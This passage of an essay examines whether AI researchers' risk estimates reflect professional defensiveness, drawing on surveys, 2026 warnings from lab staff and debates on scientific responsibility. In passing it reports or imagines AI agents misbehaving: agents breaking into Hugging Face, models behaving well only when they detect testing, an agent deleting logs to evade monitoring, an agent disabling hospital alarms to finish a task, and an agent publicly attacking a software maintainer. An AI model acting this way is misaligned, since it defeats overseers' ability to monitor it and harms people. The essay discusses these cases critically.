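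It is also unclear who is closest to AI. Staff at frontier laboratories work with the newest models, while most professors must wait until they are released. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

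One could say that the academics are one step away and too confident that nothing dramatic will happen, or equally that the laboratory staff are committed to the technology and too confident in its power. Some laboratory staff are also very frightened of it. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The theory can fit almost any result unless researchers define distance before they look at the answers.

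MacKenzie's idea is more useful as another alternative to the defensiveness hypothesis. A researcher who trains image classifiers knows first-hand how they fail, but she relies on what others report about whether people could control a superhuman agent, as a manager relies on the missile engineers. She might therefore be more confident than the specialists that everything will be fine, even if the warnings never made her feel accused.

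### Who ends up in which group

Safety researchers worry far more about catastrophe than other ML researchers do, and the seven or so safety researchers in Severin Field's earlier survey fit this pattern. People who are already worried are more likely to choose safety work, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the other researchers are in denial.

Suppose 1,000 people become ML researchers and none of them is defensive. A hundred of them put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 at 5%, so the average is 7.5%. Now 60 of the worried hundred leave to work on safety. The average among those who stay falls to about 6%, while the average among safety researchers is 30%. A survey would show a fivefold difference between the two groups, although nobody had changed their mind or judged any evidence unfairly.

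Selection can begin earlier if students who fear AI decide not to study it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. This optimism could bias risk estimates in either direction, because someone who expects AI to achieve a great deal may also expect it to do great harm.

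Surveys of other groups show that the answers depend strongly on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a slightly altered version of the Berkeley question before an event about AI and extinction, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range. Most people who attend such an event are already interested in the subject.

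For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI risk specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. They put the chance at about 21% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons.

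For these specialists, a "catastrophe" could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The team had planned to set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. A specialist could expect a catastrophe from cybercrime alone and still think that humanity was quite safe, so the specialists were not saying that extinction was twice as likely as the Berkeley researchers thought.

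Selection affected this study too. Participants needed work experience or a publication record in AI risk or governance. Some volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts. They also point out that specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Specialists may also have a professional identity to protect, since someone who has spent ten years studying a danger would be unhappy to learn that it was trivial.

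Selection may not explain much of the gap between ML researchers and safety researchers. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the argument about misalignment were no more willing to work on the problem than people who did not. If worry so rarely leads people to change careers, then worried people leaving cannot have lowered the average level of worry among ML researchers by much. But Gates asked about intentions at the end of a single conversation, and people may take years to change careers.

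Surveying the same researchers every few years would help to separate these explanations. If selection is responsible, those who later move into safety should already have been more worried than their colleagues while doing ordinary ML research. If professional identity had been holding their estimates down, the estimates should rise after they move, and by more than those of equally well-informed colleagues who stay. But that rise might only mean that they had adopted their new colleagues' opinions.

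## Builders who warn about their own work

Safety researchers chose a career that makes sense only if AI may be dangerous, so their alarm is weak evidence of how ML researchers react to an unwelcome claim. Alarm from the people who build the most capable systems is more surprising. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of others signed it too. If identity threat leads ML researchers to play down the danger, one would expect the builders to be the least likely to sign.

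They gave up little by signing, however. The statement contained no estimate of the risk and no request that anyone stop doing anything, and all three companies went on training larger models. The warnings of 2026 are better evidence because they were more specific, and at least one of them cost somebody money.

### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, aged 27, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote in the posts announcing his resignation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, which sounds like Bengio in 2019. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly,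 so they had to get there first. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and kept his job after doing so. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

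A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for a slowdown because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Wright (2026) reports in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while the American and Chinese governments dismissed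 the warnings.

The OpenAI researcher in Wright's headline is Daniel Selsam, who thinks that a slowdown would not be enough. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he argues that training leaves models with goals that nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve those goals. If a model could overpower humanity, it would have many new ways of achieving them. Selsam adds that models can increasingly tell when people are testing them, so they will behave well in tests whatever their goals are, and future experiments will reveal very little.

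*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report in Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

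### Who had something to lose

These warnings do not refute the defensiveness hypothesis, which allows for exceptions and for people who are both alarmed and defensive. For example, if the evidence warranted an estimate of 30%, Hubinger's figure could still be too low, and professional identity could be the reason.

The warnings also probably don't threaten everyone who works at a frontier laboratory. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI companies. For someone who joined for that reason, the danger gives the job its purpose. If AI turned out to be harmless, Anthropic would be an ordinary software company and Hubinger's speciality would be pointless. Professional identity could therefore raise estimates of AI risk at Anthropic, even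 if it lowers them elsewhere.

Selsam is a much better counterexample. He has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, at MIT, Microsoft Research and Stanford before OpenAI. In almost five years there, he has helped develop ways of training models to reason step by step and of pretraining them on less data, both of which make models more capable. Selsam writes that the danger comes from continued progress in anything like the current approach, whereas a defensive researcher would be expected to locate it in someone else's speciality. He also concedes to the sceptics that models still need far more data than people do and learn only superficially once their training is over. He had expected language models to become another ordinary, well-understood tool, as earlier kinds of AI had, but he changed his mind.

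Coxon also worked on making models more capable, although he was young and had less of a career invested in it. The Axios report suggests that such views are fairly common, but Mills does not name her sources, and two dozen people, some of whom worked elsewhere, are few compared with the thousands employed at the two companies.

These cases disprove a crude version of the claim, that people who build AI cannot bring themselves to believe it is dangerous. They are not a random sample, so they don't show whether professional identity lowers estimates of risk across the field.

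### The careful builder

Builders can keep a good opinion of themselves by denying the danger, or by accepting it and deciding that, if somebody must build such systems, careful people should do it. On this view, their work becomes more important as the danger grows. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore looked for "a middle way", in which it builds carefully and succeeds commercially so that other companies compete on safety too.

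Paul Christiano reasons similarly about his own position. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety oversight committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". Two months later, he told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

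Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, objects that Christiano's position at OpenAI undermines his warning, and asks why people who believe such things are not ripping the wires out of the walls. But an inspector who thinks a chemical plant is dangerous does not contradict himself by taking a job there, though he may be wasting his time if the owners can ignore him. The objection is stronger against people who train the models. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, notes that Amodei and two of OpenAI's most senior scientists signed the open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, and complains that most people who sign such letters then go back to building more powerful AI.

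Bias could lead these builders to overestimate how inevitable the technology is or how much more careful they are than their rivals, or to underestimate how much their own work speeds up the race, even if it doesn't affect their estimate of the danger. That would fit moral disengagement better than the defensiveness hypothesis.

The careful builder's argument can also be correct. Consider a company deciding whether to join a race, with invented numbers. If it stays out, its rivals will build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of winning, and because it is careful the chance of catastrophe would then be only 10%. But the extra competition makes the rivals hurry, so the risk is higher than before if one of them wins. If it rises to 22%, the overall chance of catastrophe is

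0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 22% = 18.4%,

and the company was right to join. If it rises to 27%, the total is 21.9% and the company has made things worse. The break-even point is about 24%. Nobody can estimate such a figure to within a few percentage points, and everybody who works at the company would like it to be low.

Each AI laboratory can argue that the technology is safer in its hands, but they cannot all be the most careful. OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to be a safer alternative to Google, and six years later some of its staff left to found Anthropic. One way to tell whether a builder who makes this argument is judging soundly or just comfortably is to see whether they accept it from a competitor.

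Builders who warn about their own work can also be asked what would make them stop. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a second essay by Amodei, published at the end of November. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that people can build AI safely, but he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The promise would be worth more if outsiders could tell when its condition had been met. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence did not meet it, and Amodei could fairly say that having no plan yet is different from knowing that no plan will work. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland, who works at the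 AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

A builder's fear of rivals should also depend on what the rivals are doing. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) describes an interview in which Coxon said that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. One would expect this kind of distortion from people who need a reason to keep building. But the remark was tentative, and Coxon had just left the company. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors.

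Selsam describes another belief that suits people who want to keep building. He writes that many AI researchers accept that nobody has solved the hard version of the alignment problem, but expect better models to help solve it. On that view, making models more capable is part of the solution. This could be true, since models already help with other kinds of research. Selsam worries that models may already be near the point of giving advice about alignment that is biased by their own preferences.

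The best evidence is what builders do when caution would set them back. Christiano asks people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, Anthropic's delay to pretraining is some evidence, although outsiders do not know how much the company gave up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

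### The charge that warning is self-serving

People have suspected scientists of enjoying their guilt since the atomic bomb. After Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed it, spoke of the physicists' sin, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, reportedly remarked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. His remark fits AI well, because anyone who says they may have helped end the world is also saying their work was extraordinarily important. It fits a famous scientist better than an employee who speaks to a reporter anonymously and so gets no credit.

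Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but presents them as frightening instead of hopeful. For example, a critic who says that an app controls people's minds is repeating what its salesmen tell advertisers. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, but people now say the same of AI companies. Fortune reports that sceptics see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful.

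In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everybody else. He says the industry has exploited centuries of tales about intelligent machines, along with a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot hope to understand. In this story, AI is dangerous because it is the product of their special genius. Ball thinks the builders now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he is not accusing them of lying. His explanation reverses the defensiveness hypothesis, because it holds that builders judge the danger to be higher than the evidence warrants when doing so flatters them.

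Ball is right that journalists too readily assume that the people who make the technology know best. Training a model does not teach anyone how a society might lose control of it, and that applies to Coxon as much as to LeCun. But Ball's own examples do not fit well with his claim about the industry. He says that Coxon's warning was nothing new, and mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the prophecies of Stephen Hawking. Neither Bostrom, a philosopher, nor Hawking, a physicist, ran an AI company, so the industry did not invent the story, though it may have spread it much further than they could.

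Karpf, who often analyzes essays by technology executives, is more interested in regulation. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make other companies adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the people around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

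### Whether the warnings pay

The warnings were bad advertising to the public. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a chart from Blue Rose Research dated the day after Coxon resigned. Of roughly 2,300 people polled, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day put human survival at risk, and 80% thought a great many jobs would disappear in the next five to ten years. A think tank has criticised the firm's earlier AI polling for leading questions. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. LeCun, a critic of the people giving the warnings, also thinks the warnings are terrible marketing.

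Investors may react differently from voters, because a product that could overpower humanity might also be worth a great deal of money. Anthropic sold its shares to the public that autumn, and in October Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, put the founders' combined fortune at $200 billion, an average of nearly $29 billion each. The warnings clearly did not scare investors off, but it is much harder to say whether they attracted any, since Anthropic's models were also improving quickly.

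Coxon's account offers a better test of the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising. He writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. Advertisers exaggerate in public and admit the truth among themselves. If Coxon is right, the companies' public warnings are milder than what their leaders believe, and the theory fails. The evidence so far is mainly his own account. Internal messages would settle the matter, as they did for the tobacco companies.

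Coxon also gave up his shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, since employees own none until they have stayed for six. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns part of OpenAI, so he would lose money if his warning hurt the industry and make money if it worked as hype. He also became well known. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and in November he was urging a slowdown at Stanford (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he is sincere but not much evidence that he is right, since people have also given up their homes and savings for prophecies that failed.

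Many people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Russell is a professor, Hinton is retired, and the conference authors who privately put the risk at 5% in the Berkeley survey were not promoting anything. But someone without a product can still have a stake in the warnings. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind the week after Coxon's resignation, saying that AI could kill us all. Wright reports that he now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work towards beneficial AI. BlueDot will have fewer students if people stop worrying about AI.

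Safety nonprofits also depend on donors, some of whose money comes from AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the funder's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. Those who hope for its grants have a reason to keep the public worried, but also a reason not to ruin the companies they warn about. It is hard to say which way these incentives would bias them.

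### The same test for both sides

Karpf remarks that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who consider him the good AI executive see responsible leadership in it, and people who consider him a huckster see more huckstering. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down can also be read both ways. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karpf points out that Anthropic is now winning the race, and a company in the lead has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down.

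Yet Altman and Musk also supported the plan, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI. A cynic can explain their support too, because companies that are behind gain if the leader slows down. But if self-interest would lead both the leader and its pursuers to support a slowdown, no one can tell from their support whether self-interest was the cause.

A test of motives is useful only if people also apply it to those they agree with. If Amodei's shares in Anthropic are a reason to discount his warnings, LeCun's stake in AMI Labs is a reason to discount his reassurance. Anyone who admires Coxon for giving up his shares should give the same credit to a researcher at Anthropic who loses colleagues' respect by saying openly that the danger is exaggerated. If it is suspicious when no evidence would change a sceptic's mind, it is also suspicious that Selsam expects an "ocean of future evidence"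 that models are safe and thinks we should not trust it. His reason is that the models will know when people are testing them, and he may well be right. Still, he would be easier to believe if he named a result that would reassure him, as would Jensen Huang if he named one that would raise his estimate from 0%.

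## Value-neutral science and the question of who is responsible

Anyone who warns about AI while building it has to explain why they carry on. A researcher who publishes methods and sells nothing has an easier answer: other people decide how to use them. She can agree with Hinton about the danger and still feel that it has little to do with her. People often express this view by saying that science is neutral, but the phrase can mean several things.

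### Three meanings of neutrality

Under the value-free ideal, moral values may influence which questions scientists study and which experiments they refuse to do, but not whether they accept a result. Value-neutral science is the idea that research is neither good nor bad in itself and that people can judge only its uses. A separate claim is that scientists do not have to answer for what others do with their work.

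Someone can hold any of these views without the others. A chemist could assess the evidence about a nerve agent with complete detachment and still be responsible for the act of giving the recipe to a terrorist, even if the recipe itself is neutral.

ML researchers rarely defend neutrality in print. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) lists related ideas that come up in discussion instead: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects are outside an ML researcher's expertise, and that the real culprits are those who deploy AI with bad data. These ideas are about who should answer for harm, so a researcher can believe all of them and still expect AI to do a great deal of harm.

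### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked the value-free ideal in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

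Suppose p is the probability that an AI system is dangerous, M is the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and F is the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost when

p × M < (1 − p) × F, or p < F / (F + M).

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for calling a system unsafe is a 10% probability of danger. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Two researchers who agree that the probability is 1% could therefore disagree about whether to call the system safe without either misreading the evidence.

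Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything, since they can report the probability and let officials weigh the consequences. Rudner had expected this answer and pointed out that settling on a probability of 1% also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Isaac Levi argued that people who take up science commit themselves to its standards of proof, whatever the practical consequences. More recently, Gregor Betz has suggested that scientists hedge their conclusions until nobody could reasonably doubt them.

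Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 with an example that makes Jeffrey's division of labour look difficult. Pathologists examining the livers of rats exposed to dioxin have to decide whether each borderline slide shows a tumour before anyone can calculate a probability. An ML researcher faces the same kind of choice when an agent deletes a log file and she has to record it as either an attempt to escape monitoring or a mistake. She can hedge in the paper's conclusion, but she still has to choose a label when she records the data.

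Douglas argues that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but may not take the place of evidence. By this standard, a researcher who demands strong proof of AI risk because needless regulation could delay new medicines is reasoning properly, even if she misjudges the harm regulation would do. A researcher reasons improperly if he rejects the risk because it would be awful to have spent his career on something dangerous. Both would seem equally demanding to an outsider, so a high standard of proof is weak evidence of defensiveness.

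Douglas also thinks that scientists, like everyone else, must answer for foreseeable consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes her distinction between recklessness, which is "proceeding in the face of unreasonable risk", and negligence, which is failing to foresee and reduce such a risk. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and takes no precautions might be reckless, while one who has never thought about catastrophe could be negligent but not reckless.

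### Passing the danger along

Researchers who accept Douglas's view have a motive to keep their risk estimates low, because a high estimate makes them more blameworthy. Researchers who think they are not responsible have much less of a motive. They can put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, leave the problem to users, companies or governments, and still think well of themselves. Because this protects their professional identity without denying the risk, it could explain how some researchers live with high estimates, but not why others' estimates are low. If the defensiveness hypothesis is right, the lowest estimates should come from people who both value their profession and feel responsible for its effects, which a survey could check.

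Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible for an outcome when many others contribute to it or could prevent it. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one speaker appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Many of the students who didn't go for help were visibly upset, so they had not convinced themselves that nothing was wrong.

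Diffusion of responsibility is also one of Bandura's eight forms of moral disengagement. The others are moral justification (the work serves a higher purpose), euphemistic labelling, comparison with something worse, displacement of responsibility onto an authority, playing down the consequences, dehumanising the victims, and blaming them. *AI virtues* (2020) applies Bandura's idea to AI work and adds a related habit, avoiding information about the harm one does.

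Several forms might appear along one invented chain, which starts with a method for helping AI agents plan further ahead and ends with deaths in a hospital.

| Link | What happens | What somebody might say | Bandura's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method paper | A researcher publishes the method | "Better planning will speed up medical research" | Moral justification |
| Code library | Volunteers add it to free software | "Hundreds of us work on this" | Diffusion of responsibility |
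| Model | A company uses the library to train a model | "Our rivals test theirs less than we do" | Comparison with something worse |
| Product | Another company sells the model as a "workflow assistant" | "The regulator allowed it" | Displacement of responsibility |
| Harm | The agent disables a hospital's alarms to finish a task, and patients die | "The hospital should have read the manual" | Blaming the victim |

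Every excuse in the third column could be true. Moral disengagement describes what a thought does for the person who has it, so identifying an excuse as a form of moral disengagement does not refute it.

People at the end of the chain can also blame the machine. In a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found that decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when something went morally wrong, observers held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another human.

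### What developers say

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including engineers, project managers, open-source contributors and four university researchers. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

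One academic had developed a general way to optimise models, and liked that its applications were potentially "endless". The only worrying uses he could think of were the general ways people abuse machine learning. Another person whose work was far from the finished product compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and has a customer who uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demos from other people's components, would not take full responsibility for the components and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. Closer to the product, a technical lead whose company served the defence industry said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers dealt with the customers.

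Widder and Nafus thought that the translation engineer was stating facts, although these remarks sound like excuses. He had begun by apologising that his project was too simple to be of interest. They attributed much of the pattern to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. It is a sensible way to write software, and programmers in uncontroversial fields do it too. Another interviewee said that his employer gave him no time to think about responsible AI.

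Some of the same people judged their work differently when they were outside it. One said that acquaintances asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. He wondered how much he was involved, but conceded that militaries do use AI for that. A woman whose team had to analyse videos of garment workers may have been the only one who looked closely at the footage. She noticed that the workers were there from six in the morning until nine at night, and that the software would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

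That is encouraging about ordinary harms, because it suggests that people take responsibility once they can see a victim, but there are no such videos of extinction. The interviews were about bias, surveillance and weapons, and a sample of 27 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, cannot show how common any attitude is. Most researchers in the much larger London survey held AI's creators responsible for its effects, though many may have been thinking of creators other than themselves.

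### What influential papers leave out

Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled every sentence with the qualities it presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Only two papers mentioned possible negative effects, and one of those did not discuss them further.

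Thirty-two papers mentioned a social need, so good effects came up 16 times as often as bad ones. The other 68 mentioned none. Researchers protecting their field would be expected to favor good effects over bad ones, but they would probably also have advertised the good they do more often. Most of the researchers seem to have been writing for colleagues who cared about accuracy and speed. Conference papers are also short, and heavily cited ones are often about general methods, which may explain some of the omissions.

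Birhane and colleagues conclude that ML is not value-neutral, and they are right that choosing to reward speed over, say, privacy is a value judgment. But that choice doesn't show that the researchers who made it reasoned badly about their results. Under the value-free ideal, scientists may still let their values guide what they work on.

### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that only about 10% had in effect opted out. If researchers had previously been silent because the subject was painful, many would presumably have resisted. The rate was 25% for theory papers, which the organisers had said could opt out, and 2% for applications, so the researchers whose work was closest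 to causing harm were the least likely to avoid the question. Papers by company researchers alone opted out slightly less often than papers by academics alone (7% against 11%), though that was only eight papers.

Most researchers did not spend long on their broader impact statements. The average statement was 169 words, and words for good effects were somewhat more common than words for bad ones. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers. The great majority had spent under two hours on the statement. Some called it a "bureaucratic constraint", and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified, and some were glad it had made them think. People who answer an online survey about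 a new rule may feel more strongly about it than most researchers do.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. In about 24%, the authors indicated who should act to prevent harm, including practitioners, companies, policymakers and sometimes themselves. In 9%, the authors wrote that theoretical work like theirs had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while in 10% they discussed possible consequences of theoretical work anyway. Bias (24%) and privacy (19%) were common subjects. Mass death and loss of control were not among the 11 kinds of impact the team counted.

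In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which made discussing harm optional. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found some discussion of social impact in only 33% of that year's papers. Such discussion now counted towards the page limit, which may explain much of the fall. In a sample of 231 statements, 14% warned of malicious users and 18% warned of people applying the work to the wrong task. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 11% and carried one out in 2%.

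Authors commonly argued in these statements that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones. Each author may be right, but a thousand papers that each make surveillance slightly cheaper together make it much cheaper. Some of the conference's ethics reviewers reasoned the same way, and one thought that the question of using certain doubtful datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". But when reviewers asked for changes, every author who replied agreed to at least some of them. That does not look like stubborn denial, though agreeing took little effort and the authors wanted their papers accepted.

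Conferences still make it easy for researchers to say nothing about the consequences of their work. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) contains leftover instructions from a conference template, which give authors a ready-made statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In the NeurIPS checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the organisers ask about harms but add that they expect many papers to be foundational and unconnected with any application. A researcher who doesn't discuss consequences may only be following custom.

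### When nobody can be blamed

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements make it impossible to hold anyone to account. They used 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them technical, to identify 20 conditions that cause this. They then examined an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, in which an agent publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he or she rejected its proposed code change. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in the incident. The agent had an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

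"Impossible" is too strong for this case, because a rule that every agent must have a registered owner would change the arrangement, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible when arrangements change. They also built their list from literature found by searching for the word "unaccountable" and its relatives, which was likely to turn up cases of unaccountability. But they point out that some organisations benefit when nobody can trace a decision, and have no reason to fix that. Some practitioners they interviewed had never come across any standards of accountability.

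### In defence of the researcher

Researchers who decline responsibility have a reasonable case. Thousands of people contribute to an AI system, most papers make little difference to it, and other researchers would have published many of the same results anyway. Suppose a new method will lead to harm to 1,000 people a year, and a rival group would have published it six months later. Publishing first adds about 500 victims, which is far fewer than the method will harm in total but still matters. The rival group can make the same calculation about its own work.

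The uses of research are also hard to foresee, especially when the work is far from any application. Someone who proves a theorem about optimisation in 2005 cannot know that it will help to train a chatbot, let alone how people will use the chatbot. Holding her responsible for everything that followed would also mean giving her credit for any medical discoveries.

The best argument for value-neutral science is the division of labour. Chemists publish new compounds, and drug regulators decide which ones people may take. Few chemists would be good at the regulators' job. Many ML researchers say they are unqualified to predict social effects, and requiring them to write a paragraph about those effects may do no good. The researchers Gates interviewed who assumed that others were handling the problem were relying on this division.

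Value-neutral science works only if someone else considers the consequences of the research. University ethics boards often do not, and *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) quotes the American rule that they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge. NeurIPS had over 9,000 submissions in 2020, and its reviewers passed 13 to ethics advisers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Regulators and users may also lack information that only developers have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user remains mainly responsible.

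A researcher who relies on governments to deal with the danger should want them to have the knowledge and power to do it. She cannot consistently leave that work to them and oppose every regulation they propose.

### Faces, cars and agents

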